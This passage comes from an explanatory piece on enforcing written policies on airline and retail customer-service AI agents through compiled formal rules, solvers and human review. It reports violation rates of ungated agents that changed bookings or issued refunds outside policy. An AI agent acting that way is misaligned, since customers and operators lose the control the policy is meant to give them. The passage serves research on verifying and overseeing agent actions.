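Sometimes only the policy's owner can say which reading of a rule is right. The airline's agent must list the details of an action and get a "yes" before it changes a booking, but it is unclear whether a customer who says yes to two changes at once must say yes again before the second. Yu and colleagues assumed that the customer must, and found violations in 66.3% of the ungated airline agent's changes. If one yes covers both changes, the rate is 36.8%. In retail, the rate falls from 30.8% to 13.6% under the same reading. Much of what a gate prevents can therefore depend on how one ambiguous sentence is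 read. A solver can show that the two readings lead to different decisions, but not which reading is right.

A missing rule is the hardest error to notice. Of the 40 violations that remained in the gated retail conversations, 21 broke two rules that the compiler had never produced. One limits where a refund may go, and the other forbids exchanging an item for itself. Replaying successful conversations won't reveal such gaps, because the replay counts only refusals and a missing rule causes none. The hand-written rules originally lacked both rules too, which Yu and colleagues discovered only when a second model reviewed a sample of conversations and flagged three calls.

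A solver can make a person's review easier. AWS's service generates scenarios that the formal rules allow and asks the user whether they should be possible. For the faulty 24-hour rule, one scenario could be "the booking is 30 hours old and the agent may cancel it". A manager could reject this without reading a formula. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) tested a related idea with access policies in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*. Their tool describes in readable form which requests a policy allows, and it rejects a simplified description that differs too much from the exact one. These descriptions raised people's accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of reviewing policy changes.

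A generated scenario can include only what the formal rules mention. If no rule refers to the card that receives a refund, the card won't appear in any scenario. To find that gap, a reviewer has to start from the written policy. Zwerdling and colleagues built a screen that shows which of the policy's sentences no rule covers. Yu and colleagues' compiler produced candidate rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. Some of the other sections may contain nothing that a gate could enforce, but a person has to read them to find out.
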